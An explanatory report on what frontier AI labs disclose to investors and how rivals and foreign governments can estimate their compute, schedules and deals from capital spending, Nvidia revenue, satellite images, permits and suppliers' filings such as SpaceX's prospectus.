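# What investors are told about frontier AI work, and what rivals and foreign states learn from it

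## Why AI companies must inform their investors

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, do little else. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are parts of much larger companies, and xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Training a model requires an enormous calculation on many thousands of specialised chips, and the lab needs more chips to run the finished model for customers. The industry calls this computing capacity compute, and measures it in chips, operations or electrical power. Labs pay for it partly with investors' money. Investors want to know what they are paying for, and often have a legal right to know, but what they learn may also reach rival labs and foreign governments.

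### Why the labs need outside money

Spending on compute has grown very fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

Anthropic could have paid that particular bill from its own sales, which were $17 billion in the same quarter, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). It had also raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Given those figures, it is hard to see why the company would want more money.

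AI companies need shareholders' money to back large bills that have yet to come due. Labs reserve chips and data centres years ahead through purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy goods or services later. Anthropic's commitments came to more than $895 billion in early November 2026, Rubio-Licht reported, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. Spread evenly over the 17 quarters from October 2026, that $448 billion is about $26 billion a quarter, or roughly one and a half times the company's entire revenue in the quarter just ended. (The real payments won't be even, and revenue has been growing quickly, so this only gives a sense of scale.) Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract, so its income could shrink next month while its commitments stay fixed for years. A supplier deciding whether to build for a lab will therefore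 look at how much shareholders' money stands behind the lab's promise to pay.

This is why recent fundraisings have been so large. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time, and Anthropic (2026) put its own proceeds at about $91.6 billion, plus $26.0 billion from a separate sale to chip and cloud companies. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that the completed round totaled $122 billion. Of Amazon's $50 billion investment, $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut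 after record IPO* (2026).

OpenAI raised more in November, but reports differ on the amount. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gave a figure of $11 billion on November 6. Six days later, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) cited a CNBC report of $15 billion. OpenAI may have raised more money in between, or one of the figures may be wrong.

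Using the lower figure, these sums come to about $390 billion in one year for three companies, including Amazon's conditional money and whatever SpaceX spends on rockets. All AI companies raised a little over $200 billion in 2025, half of all technology funding, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026). S&P Global also warned that venture capital is limited at this scale, and that each new sale of shares reduces existing owners' percentage stakes. The big labs have therefore begun to borrow as well, using the chips as collateral.

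So far, investors have provided the money. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argued from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. That looks right for now, but Anthropic told its investors a great deal, so its case doesn't show what would happen to a company that refused to.

### Private and listed companies

A private company sells its shares to buyers it has picked, on terms the two sides negotiate. A listed company's shares trade on a stock exchange, where almost anyone can buy them.

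In the United States, what a company must tell investors depends first on how it sells its shares. It must either register the offer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, or qualify for an exemption. If it registers, it must give investors a prospectus in a prescribed form. The main exemptions cover sales to institutions and wealthy individuals, on the theory that such buyers can look after themselves. The law doesn't prescribe what a seller must disclose to these buyers, but it does prohibit lying to them.

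Anthropic used both routes in the same week. It registered its public offering but not the $26.0 billion sale, in which, Anthropic said, seven companies bought shares at the public price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Google also owns a rival lab, so an investor in this industry can be a competitor too.

After listing its shares, a US company must file accounts every quarter and a fuller report every year, and promptly report certain large events. It also may not give important unpublished news to favoured investors unless they have agreed to keep it confidential. These rules have applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. They don't apply to OpenAI, which remains private. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to parent companies that publish detailed accounts, but an outsider can't easily tell which part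 of the spending is the lab's.

### Who gets told what

Information about a lab's business goes to three audiences: the general public, people whom the company is asking to invest, and existing shareholders.

A private company has to tell the general public very little. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC, the draft was confidential, and the announcement was a few sentences long and gave no financial figures. The public otherwise gets press releases, for which the company chooses the figures. The May fundraising notice put Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $47 billion, but companies calculate run-rate revenue in different ways. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of the labs' revenue, funding, staff and computing costs, draws on company statements and on press reports, which mostly rely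 on insiders or on documents given to journalists. It warns that no single entry is completely reliable.

People a private company asks to invest see much more. They typically get a presentation, financial projections and a chance to ask questions, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement. The company decides how much to show, and a buyer who finds it too little can decline to invest. In a public offering, investors get their information from a prospectus, which anyone can read. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) noted that this was how the company's finances became fully public for the first time. The SEC does not vouch for the contents of a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether it is accurate or adequate. The company is responsible for both, and investors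 can sue over a false statement.

Existing shareholders of a private company have information rights under contract or statute, which usually cover the company's accounts and sometimes its budgets. A large early backer may see quarterly figures that an employee with a few shares never sees. Shareholders of a listed company mostly get what the company publishes. Listing therefore removes most of the difference between what existing shareholders, prospective investors and the public are told, and a rival can read what the company publishes like anyone else.

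### What counts as material

Much of US disclosure law depends on whether a fact is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court has also described a material fact as one that significantly alters the "total mix" of information available. The Court set this test in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a case about what shareholders must know before a vote. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), it applied the test to buying and selling shares.

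Suppose a lab plans to train its next model in one new data centre, and a fire there delays the model by nine months. That fire is material, unlike one in the staff canteen, because a reasonable investor would want to know about it before buying shares.

In Basic, the Court judged whether an uncertain event was material by weighing its probability against its size. A one-in-ten chance of losing a data centre could be material even though the loss probably won't occur. This matters for AI companies because the outcome of a half-finished training run is uncertain.

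A company must disclose a material fact only when something else creates a duty to speak, such as a required form, a sale of shares, or an earlier statement that would mislead without that fact. Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A $1 billion contract would transform most businesses, but it is about a tenth of one percent of Anthropic's commitments, so a very large lab can probably leave out individual deals that a rival would want to know about.

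The test also does not depend on who else reads the disclosure. A nine-month delay is important to an investor because it changes what the company will earn, and it is important to a competitor for nearly the same reason.

### What a leak is

Here, "leak" means information that reaches rivals or foreign governments through a channel meant for investors, whether or not anyone broke a rule. The term includes a foreign analyst downloading a prospectus that the company was obliged to publish, but excludes information that gets out through other channels, even if people would ordinarily call that a leak.

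An example from the autumn of 2026 fits both senses. *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave investors its headline third-quarter results in mid-October, and the New York Times reported them within a day. The Times reported revenue of $16.8 billion, and on November 2 the company filed its own figure of $17 billion. Newspaper readers therefore had the number more than two weeks early, with an error of about one percent.

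Information about frontier AI work can also get out in ways that have nothing to do with investors. A spy may copy a model or a research document from a lab's computers, and the remedy for that is better security. An employee who suspects wrongdoing may go to a regulator or the press. A company may also publish information for reasons unrelated to raising money. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates its compute, so that the public can follow the pace of progress. Rivals can use these figures just as they could use leaked ones, but Anthropic did not have to disclose them to get funding.

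Real cases can be hard to classify. Epoch AI used internal projections obtained by the news site The Information to estimate how Anthropic's spending divides between research computing and other costs. Sharing those projections counts as a leak here only if an investor did it, not an employee, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

### What a rival would want to know

Revenue is interesting to a competitor, but it is a poor guide to who will have the best model next year. Five other things would be worth more to a rival lab or a foreign government:

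1. How much compute the lab has. This limits how large a model it can train and how many experiments it can run. Estimates exist, but they are rough. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI could only say that the figure at the end of 2025 lay somewhere between 1 million and 2.5 million, because Google does not show how it splits its chips between the lab and its other businesses.

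2. How the lab divides that compute between research, training and serving customers.

3. Its schedule: when new data centres open, when the next big training run starts, and when the resulting model will be ready. A competitor who knows this knows how long it has to respond.

4. How capable its unreleased models are. Labs use new models internally before they sell them, so the products on the market understate what a lab can do.

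5. How its methods work, meaning the algorithms, the data and the many small decisions that go into training. With the other four a rival can plan. With this one it can copy.

The division of compute probably looks like the dullest of these, and it is worth a calculation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

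$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the compute set aside for research. Take two labs with the same staff and the same total number of chips, one of which gives research 60% of them and the other 30%. On this model the first makes progress about 37% faster, since $2^{0.45} \approx 1.37$. An observer who knew only the totals would call them equal. The exponents are guesses, but the ranking of the two labs doesn't depend on them. Tadepalli used the same reasoning to dispute a finding by the evaluator METR that AI itself accounted for 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Allowing for the extra research compute that a lab would buy once AI had made its staff more productive, he put AI's share below half.

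Investors' channels are likely to reveal the amount of compute most readily, because every chip comes with an invoice or a contract, and methods least, because an investor can judge a business without knowing its algorithms. But financing can also reveal items in the middle of the list. For example, if Amazon paid its conditional $35 billion while OpenAI was still private, and had not waived the condition, anyone who saw the payment could infer that OpenAI had reached the milestone.

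A lab can raise money on this scale from private investors without first telling the public much about these five things. Anthropic had raised its $141 billion before it published full accounts, and investors have valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion while it remains private. But those investors saw more than the public did, and some of them build competing models or sell chips to companies that do. A government that relies on a private lab to stay ahead of a foreign adversary has the same problem, and it has less control than the lab over who sees the information.

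## From reported capital spending to computing capacity

Every quarter, listed companies report their capital expenditure (capex), which is what they spend on lasting assets such as buildings, machinery and chips. At the few companies that build most of the world's large data centres, AI now accounts for so much of this spending that an outsider can use it to roughly estimate the number of chips, and then what a lab could train with them. The method needs only public documents and some arithmetic, so a foreign ministry can use it as easily as a stock analyst.

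### What the companies report

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies also give investors a forecast of the full year's spending, called guidance.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
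| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft's quarterly figure is approximate because it is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' figures. Alphabet and Amazon have told investors to expect a large increase in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars that year.

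Oracle is the fifth big builder, and its fiscal year follows a different calendar. Epoch AI put its capital spending at about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly three times what it spent in 2024. These five companies, known as hyperscalers, own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

Much of the money goes to Nvidia. In the quarter ended October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres.

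### From dollars to training runs

An analyst can convert spending into electrical power, into chips, or into the number of operations a training run could perform:

$$\text{power capacity} = \frac{\text{capital spending} \times \text{share for AI}}{\text{cost per gigawatt}}$$

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{spending on chips}}{\text{price per chip}}$$

$$\text{training operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

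Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Estimates of the cost per gigawatt vary. Epoch AI currently uses $38 billion, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, has put it at about $50 billion. The estimates may differ partly because they define a gigawatt differently. Epoch AI's figures refer to the power that reaches the computing equipment. A whole site, including cooling and other overheads, draws about 1.3 times as much, so its cost per gigawatt is nearer $30 billion. Confusing the two measures can cause an error of more than a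 quarter.

Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 is a convenient example because Meta buys mostly Nvidia chips, whose prices outsiders know fairly well. Meta doesn't publish the share of this spending that goes to AI, so the example assumes 60% to 90%. Dividing the AI spending by $38–50 billion per gigawatt gives the power in gigawatts.

The analyst first has to separate spending on chips from the rest. Servers and networking make up 68% of Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, close to the 65% that Alphabet reported for its technical infrastructure in the same quarter. Networking is roughly a fifth of that 68%, so chips and the servers around them come to about 55% of the AI spending. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earns $38,000 to $49,000 for each GB300, a chip equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. For simplicity, the example assumes that Meta bought only GB300s.

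The last rows estimate how much computation the chips could perform in a training run. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab gets between 33% and 80% of the company's AI compute. A GB300 can perform about $5 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second at its peak. The calculation uses a 90-day run and assumes utilisation of 25% to 45%.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending | $34.9 billion | $34.9 billion | $34.9 billion |
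| Spending on AI (60%, 75%, 90%) | $20.9 billion | $26.2 billion | $31.4 billion |
| Power (at $50, $44, $38 billion per gigawatt) | 0.42 GW | 0.59 GW | 0.83 GW |
| Spending on chips (55% of AI spending) | $11.5 billion | $14.4 billion | $17.3 billion |
| Chips (at $49,000, $43,000, $38,000) | 235,000 | 335,000 | 455,000 |
| The lab's chips (33%, 50%, 80%) | 78,000 | 167,000 | 364,000 |
| Operations in 90 days (25%, 35%, 45% utilisation) | $0.8 \times 10^{27}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{27}$ | $6.4 \times 10^{27}$ |

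The power estimates provide a check on the chip count. A GB300 needs about 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment. Dividing the power estimates by that figure gives 190,000 to 375,000 chips, somewhat fewer than the price method gives. One reason is that part of the money in the "chips" row goes to companies that assemble the servers rather than to Nvidia.

The high estimate of the chips is about twice the low one, but the high estimate of the operations is more than eight times the low one. This wider range overstates the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extreme values at once. If the errors are independent, the likely range narrows to about 1.3–4 × 10²⁷ operations, or a factor of 1.8 either way. More than half of the remaining uncertainty (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale) comes from one input, the lab's share of the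 company's chips. A better estimate of the cost per gigawatt or the price of a chip would hardly narrow the range.

Even so, by the middle estimate, Meta bought 167,000 chips in a single quarter, equivalent to about 420,000 H100s. In 2024 it trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest models of its day, on 16,000 H100s.

### Where the errors come from

Companies pay for equipment before they can use it. An assembler must first fit the chips into servers, which then need a building with power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip is first used between 1.5 and six months after its sale. Because purchases are growing so quickly, a large part of any company's stock is new and may not be running yet. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running (range 55% to 88%).

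Buildings take longer. At the sites Epoch AI was tracking in late 2025, reaching one gigawatt took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. So some of Meta's $34.9 billion paid for capacity that won't open until about 2028, while some of the chips Meta switched on that quarter went into buildings it had paid for earlier. If spending were steady, these two effects would roughly cancel out. But Meta's spending grew 80% in a year, so the formula overstates the capacity running now.

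Rented capacity causes an error in the other direction. Oracle leases its buildings and has told investors that the vast majority of its capital spending goes on equipment. Dividing its $35 billion by the full cost of $38 billion a gigawatt gives 0.9 gigawatts, but dividing by the $26 billion that covers servers and networking gives 1.3. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start renting the sites in 2028 and 2029. The other owners' 80% is not Meta's capital spending, and Fitzgerald wasn't sure whether Meta's own 20% would be counted either.

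Reported capital spending includes some leases. Amazon's $78.7 billion includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it, which suggests that its total also includes at least some rented capacity. Two companies that rent identical buildings on different terms can therefore report quite different capital spending.

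The method barely works for OpenAI and Anthropic, because cloud companies own virtually all the chips they use. The spending appears in the owner's accounts, usually without the tenant's name, and the tenant can change without any new spending. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre near Memphis. The deal moved computing capacity equivalent to about 280,000 H100s from SpaceX's lab to a competitor without changing SpaceX's past capital spending.

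Reported capital spending also includes money that isn't for AI. Amazon spent $51.1 billion of its total, or 65%, on its cloud business, and much of the rest went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Some of the cloud spending is on ordinary servers for storing files and running websites. Amazon says that customers who use more AI also buy more ordinary cloud services, so the two kinds of spending rise together and are hard to tell apart.

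A partial disclosure may reveal little about how a company divides its AI spending. In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes the AI systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. These recommendation systems run on chips similar to those used for other AI work. Epoch AI calculated that if 70% of Meta's capital spending went to AI and 51% to the core business, the recommendation systems might take only 30% of the AI spending. Under other splits consistent with Meta's statement, they might take most of it.

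Even an exact count of a company's AI chips would not show who uses them. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that about half of the company's AI compute served its cloud business in 2025. This split doesn't give Google DeepMind's share, because some of the cloud half runs DeepMind's models for business customers and some of the other half is unrelated to DeepMind. Epoch AI guesses that the lab accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% of the total (with a range from 32% to 67%).

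The accounts give almost no information about how a lab splits its computing capacity between training, research and serving customers. One clue for DeepMind is a line in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.8 billion in 2025 and consists mainly of shared AI research. Epoch AI takes it as weak evidence that DeepMind used the equivalent of about a million H100s for research and development. But the line also includes salaries, data, philanthropy and legal costs, and Epoch AI leaves the figure out of its model. Labs also rarely put all their chips into one run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed the following year used 32,000. The bottom row of the table is therefore better read as an upper limit on what the lab's share of one quarter's chips could do in 90 days than as a forecast of Meta's next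 model.

### Epoch AI's estimates for five labs

Epoch AI has applied methods of this kind to the main US labs, using whatever evidence was best for each. Its figures for the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents, are:

| Lab | Main evidence | Estimate | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | its own statement of its power capacity | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and a guess at the lab's share | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
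| Anthropic | OpenAI's estimate of its power capacity | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX's statements about two sites | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

These estimates rank the labs only loosely because most of the ranges overlap. For DeepMind, the uncertainty grows with each step of the estimate. The top of Epoch AI's range for the chips that Google owns is 1.4 times the bottom. That ratio rises to 1.7 after the discount for chips that are not yet running, and to 2.5 after the guess at DeepMind's share. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has stated how many chips it installed, and its lab was still their only user at the end of 2025.

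OpenAI's figure can be used to test whether spending is a good guide to capacity. Epoch AI made a second estimate from the lab's reported cloud bills, which were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. For the end of 2025 it got 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million it had derived from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 from the bills and 384,000 from power. When capacity triples within a year, that year's total spending is an awkward guide to capacity on the last day, because the analyst has to guess how the growth was spread.

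The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. The estimate of its capacity relies on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a leaked memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. That figure would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. Perhaps most of Anthropic's growth came late in the year, its Amazon and Google chips were cheaper, or the two companies count their costs differently. OpenAI also had a reason to skew the figure, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Epoch AI used the power figure and widened the range of its estimate.

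The formulas work much better for a company with only one business. CoreWeave, a listed company that rents out AI chips, has published its power capacity every quarter and, up to 2024, its number of chips. Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave was running the equivalent of 781,000 H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of only 758,000 to 805,000. At typical rental prices, those chips should have brought in about $4.9 billion that year, and CoreWeave's revenue was $5.1 billion.

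### Checking against Nvidia's sales

Money spent on Nvidia chips becomes revenue for Nvidia or a middleman, so Nvidia's accounts can be used to check its customers' accounts. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, gives data-centre revenue of $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other clouds, industry and enterprises. The $60.1 billion is about 29% of the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in nearly the same months, though it probably includes sales to Oracle. It seems plausible that the remaining 71% paid for buildings, warehouses, ordinary servers and the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

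The same check can be applied to the Meta example. Epoch AI put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 13% in 2025. If that share still held in the autumn of 2026, Meta bought about $14 billion of Nvidia equipment in the quarter. The middle estimate above implies about $18 billion for servers and networking from all suppliers. Chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, which made up about a fifth of Meta's stock of chips at the end of 2025, could account for the difference. The check is partly circular, because Epoch AI used Meta's capital spending to arrive at the 13%. It started from financial analysts' estimate of 11% and raised it because the lower figure would have meant that the share of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia fell during 2025, which it found hard to believe.

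Nvidia's revenue can also be used to estimate the total number of its chips, regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI divides the revenue from each generation of chips by an estimated price. It estimates that by October 2025 Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the generation that includes the H100, and 2.54 million of the next one, Blackwell, outside China. Huang had put the numbers at 4 million and 3 million, so the estimates were about 8% too high and 15% too low. This test isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI already knew Huang's figures and had adjusted its prices for the older generation partly to account for them. For most chips, nobody has published a number to compare with, and the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of two.

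### Checking against satellite images and permits

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat each unit can remove, and uses this to estimate how much power the computers inside draw. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

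Permits also give information about future capacity. A data centre needs a permit to run emergency diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size. Epoch AI had six sources for the site OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, and their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

Estimates of a data centre's power capacity from photographs of its cooling equipment can be badly wrong if an analyst misreads the photograph. Epoch AI at first misidentified the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which was impossible for its size. Amazon's standard data centres are harder to estimate this way because they have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's database also covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute (between 30% and 79%), so adding up the sites can't confirm a hyperscaler's total.

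The dollar figures in such databases also do not confirm what companies report. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists that site at 237 megawatts and $9.0 billion, but the cost is just the power multiplied by the standard figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. Comparing it with Alphabet's capital spending would therefore test only that standard figure. The images are independent evidence about power and dates.

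The Omaha site also shows why power is an unreliable measure of compute. Epoch AI expects the site's power to grow by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, and its compute to grow to four and a half times its September 2026 level, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Even with a good photograph, an observer needs to know which chips are inside to estimate the site's compute.

### How much a rival learns

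Of the five things a rival would most want to know, the amount of compute is the one that capital spending reveals best. An outsider can get the AI compute of a whole company to within a factor of about 1.5, and often closer. Growth is easier to estimate than the level. If an analyst has Meta's AI share wrong by the same proportion every year, the mistake drops out when one year is compared with the next, and an 80% rise in capital spending still means a large rise in compute. (If the AI share is itself rising, compute is growing faster still.)

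Competitors can learn part of the lab's schedule. They know from guidance that the hyperscalers intend to spend more in 2027, and suppliers' forecasts extend further. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reported that Nvidia had raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year ending January 2028 from 70% to 75%. Microsoft's cut of $5 billion showed that some of its capacity was running late, about a tenth of a gigawatt if the whole sum was for complete data centres. Satellite images can then show when the roofs and cooling equipment were installed at a particular site. None of these sources gives the day a training run starts.

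To learn how a company divides its compute, outsiders depend on what executives choose to say. One sentence from Ashkenazi to investors about Google's cloud business is now a main input to the best public estimate of DeepMind's compute. Google gave no such figure for 2024, so Epoch AI could only put the lab's share between 25% and 75%. The split between research and serving customers matters at least as much to competitors, who can't work it out from capital spending.

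A rival learns almost nothing about a lab's capability or methods from its capital spending, because a chip costs the same whether the lab that uses it has good algorithms or bad ones. The little a rival does learn comes from the commentary that accompanies the accounts. In October 2026 Meta told investors that Muse, its AI system, was very expensive to run and that it expected to improve its cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. If Meta is right, a year of better methods will change what it can do with its chips by more than the eightfold spread in the worked example, even if its capital spending stays the same.

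## What suppliers and business partners reveal about a private lab

Most of the companies that rent chips to a private lab, build its data centres or own its shares are listed, and their filings can reveal deals that the lab never has to report. The capital spending figures in these filings rarely show which lab will use the chips, but other parts sometimes do. Whether a filing reveals a deal depends largely on the size of the partner.

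TeraWulf, a small listed data-centre company, has leased about 401 megawatts of capacity to Anthropic for twenty years, with delivery between late 2027 and 2028. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, takes these terms from TeraWulf's Form 8-K, a notice that listed companies must file within four business days of signing a material contract outside their ordinary business. If the 401 megawatts is power for computing equipment, it's enough for about 180,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, although Anthropic will probably be using newer ones by the time the capacity is delivered. A lease of that size is a major event for TeraWulf, but Amazon could sign one without mentioning it.

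### SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it through the lab that makes the Grok models. On May 20, 2026, SpaceX published the prospectus for its share sale. It disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and that either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted the passage the same day, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments. Anthropic was still private and did not announce its own draft prospectus until twelve days later. Its spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

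SpaceX could hardly have left the contract out, because Anthropic's payments would add $15 billion a year to revenue that totaled $18.7 billion in 2025. The SEC also pressed for detail. In a May 29 letter quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, its staff listed the $1.25 billion among revisions that SpaceX had made in response to an earlier comment. They then asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the contract itself, which is required when a company's business substantially depends on the contract. SpaceX argued that it could leave the contract unfiled because of the 90-day exit, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

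Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had meanwhile described the deal on X as a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel on 90 days' notice. Four days later, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a third version, in which either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. The amendment's terms set a minimum of about 180 days, while the May filing implied 90 and Musk's wording suggested 270.

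The amendment also gave the number of chips, about 325,000. At the full fee, Anthropic was paying about $3,850 a month for each chip, or $5.27 an hour, a useful figure for anyone else negotiating with a cloud company. Google's agreement with SpaceX, disclosed on June 5, is for about 110,000 chips at $920 million a month, more than twice the price per chip. Google is probably getting newer chips, since the Memphis site that Anthropic rented includes H100s and H200s.

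Google's agreement also had a deadline. Google could leave or take fewer chips if SpaceX hadn't delivered them by September 30, 2026, after a month's grace. The full fee would start only in October. Cape Fear Advisors inferred that SpaceX hadn't yet built the capacity, because a company with idle chips would have charged for them immediately.

The most useful thing a rival lab could infer was probably how much Anthropic needed compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. The Memphis site added about 280,000, nearly a quarter of that, and Anthropic was willing to rent it from a competitor that could take it back. The Deep Dive reported that the new capacity would go mainly to serving Claude's subscribers. The rental was therefore better evidence of demand for Claude than of Anthropic's next model, although it may have freed other chips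 for training.

SpaceX also disclosed that its own lab was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, its newer site, and that it expected future models to grow toward "multiple trillions of parameters" (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). The location is the more valuable fact, because an observer who knows it can estimate the site's power capacity from satellite images and permits, and so put an upper limit on the size of the training run.

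The parameter count adds little. Musk had already said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have six trillion. And the computation needed for training is roughly

$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and $D$ is the number of pieces it learns from. Many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time. If one model uses 5% of its parameters and another of the same total size uses all of them, the first needs a twentieth of the computation for the same data. SpaceX gave neither $N$ nor $D$.

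### The deleted construction cost

A US company can submit draft prospectuses to the SEC confidentially, so it doesn't have to reveal sensitive information if it abandons the offering. If it goes ahead, the drafts become public. National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026) explained that anyone can then compare them with the final version to see what changed.

SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (March 30, 2026) gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters of chips at Colossus II, against an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million. By June, the text described the costs only as "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". It isn't clear why. SpaceX may have wanted to keep the number from competitors, or it may have been unable to support the comparison to the SEC's satisfaction.

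PitchBook, a research firm owned by Morningstar, found the deletion and combined the figure with Anthropic's monthly fee. It concluded that SpaceX would recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month, or in 2.2 months if the true cost was double, as told in Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. (Half of 2.2 is 1.1, so the two results don't quite agree.)

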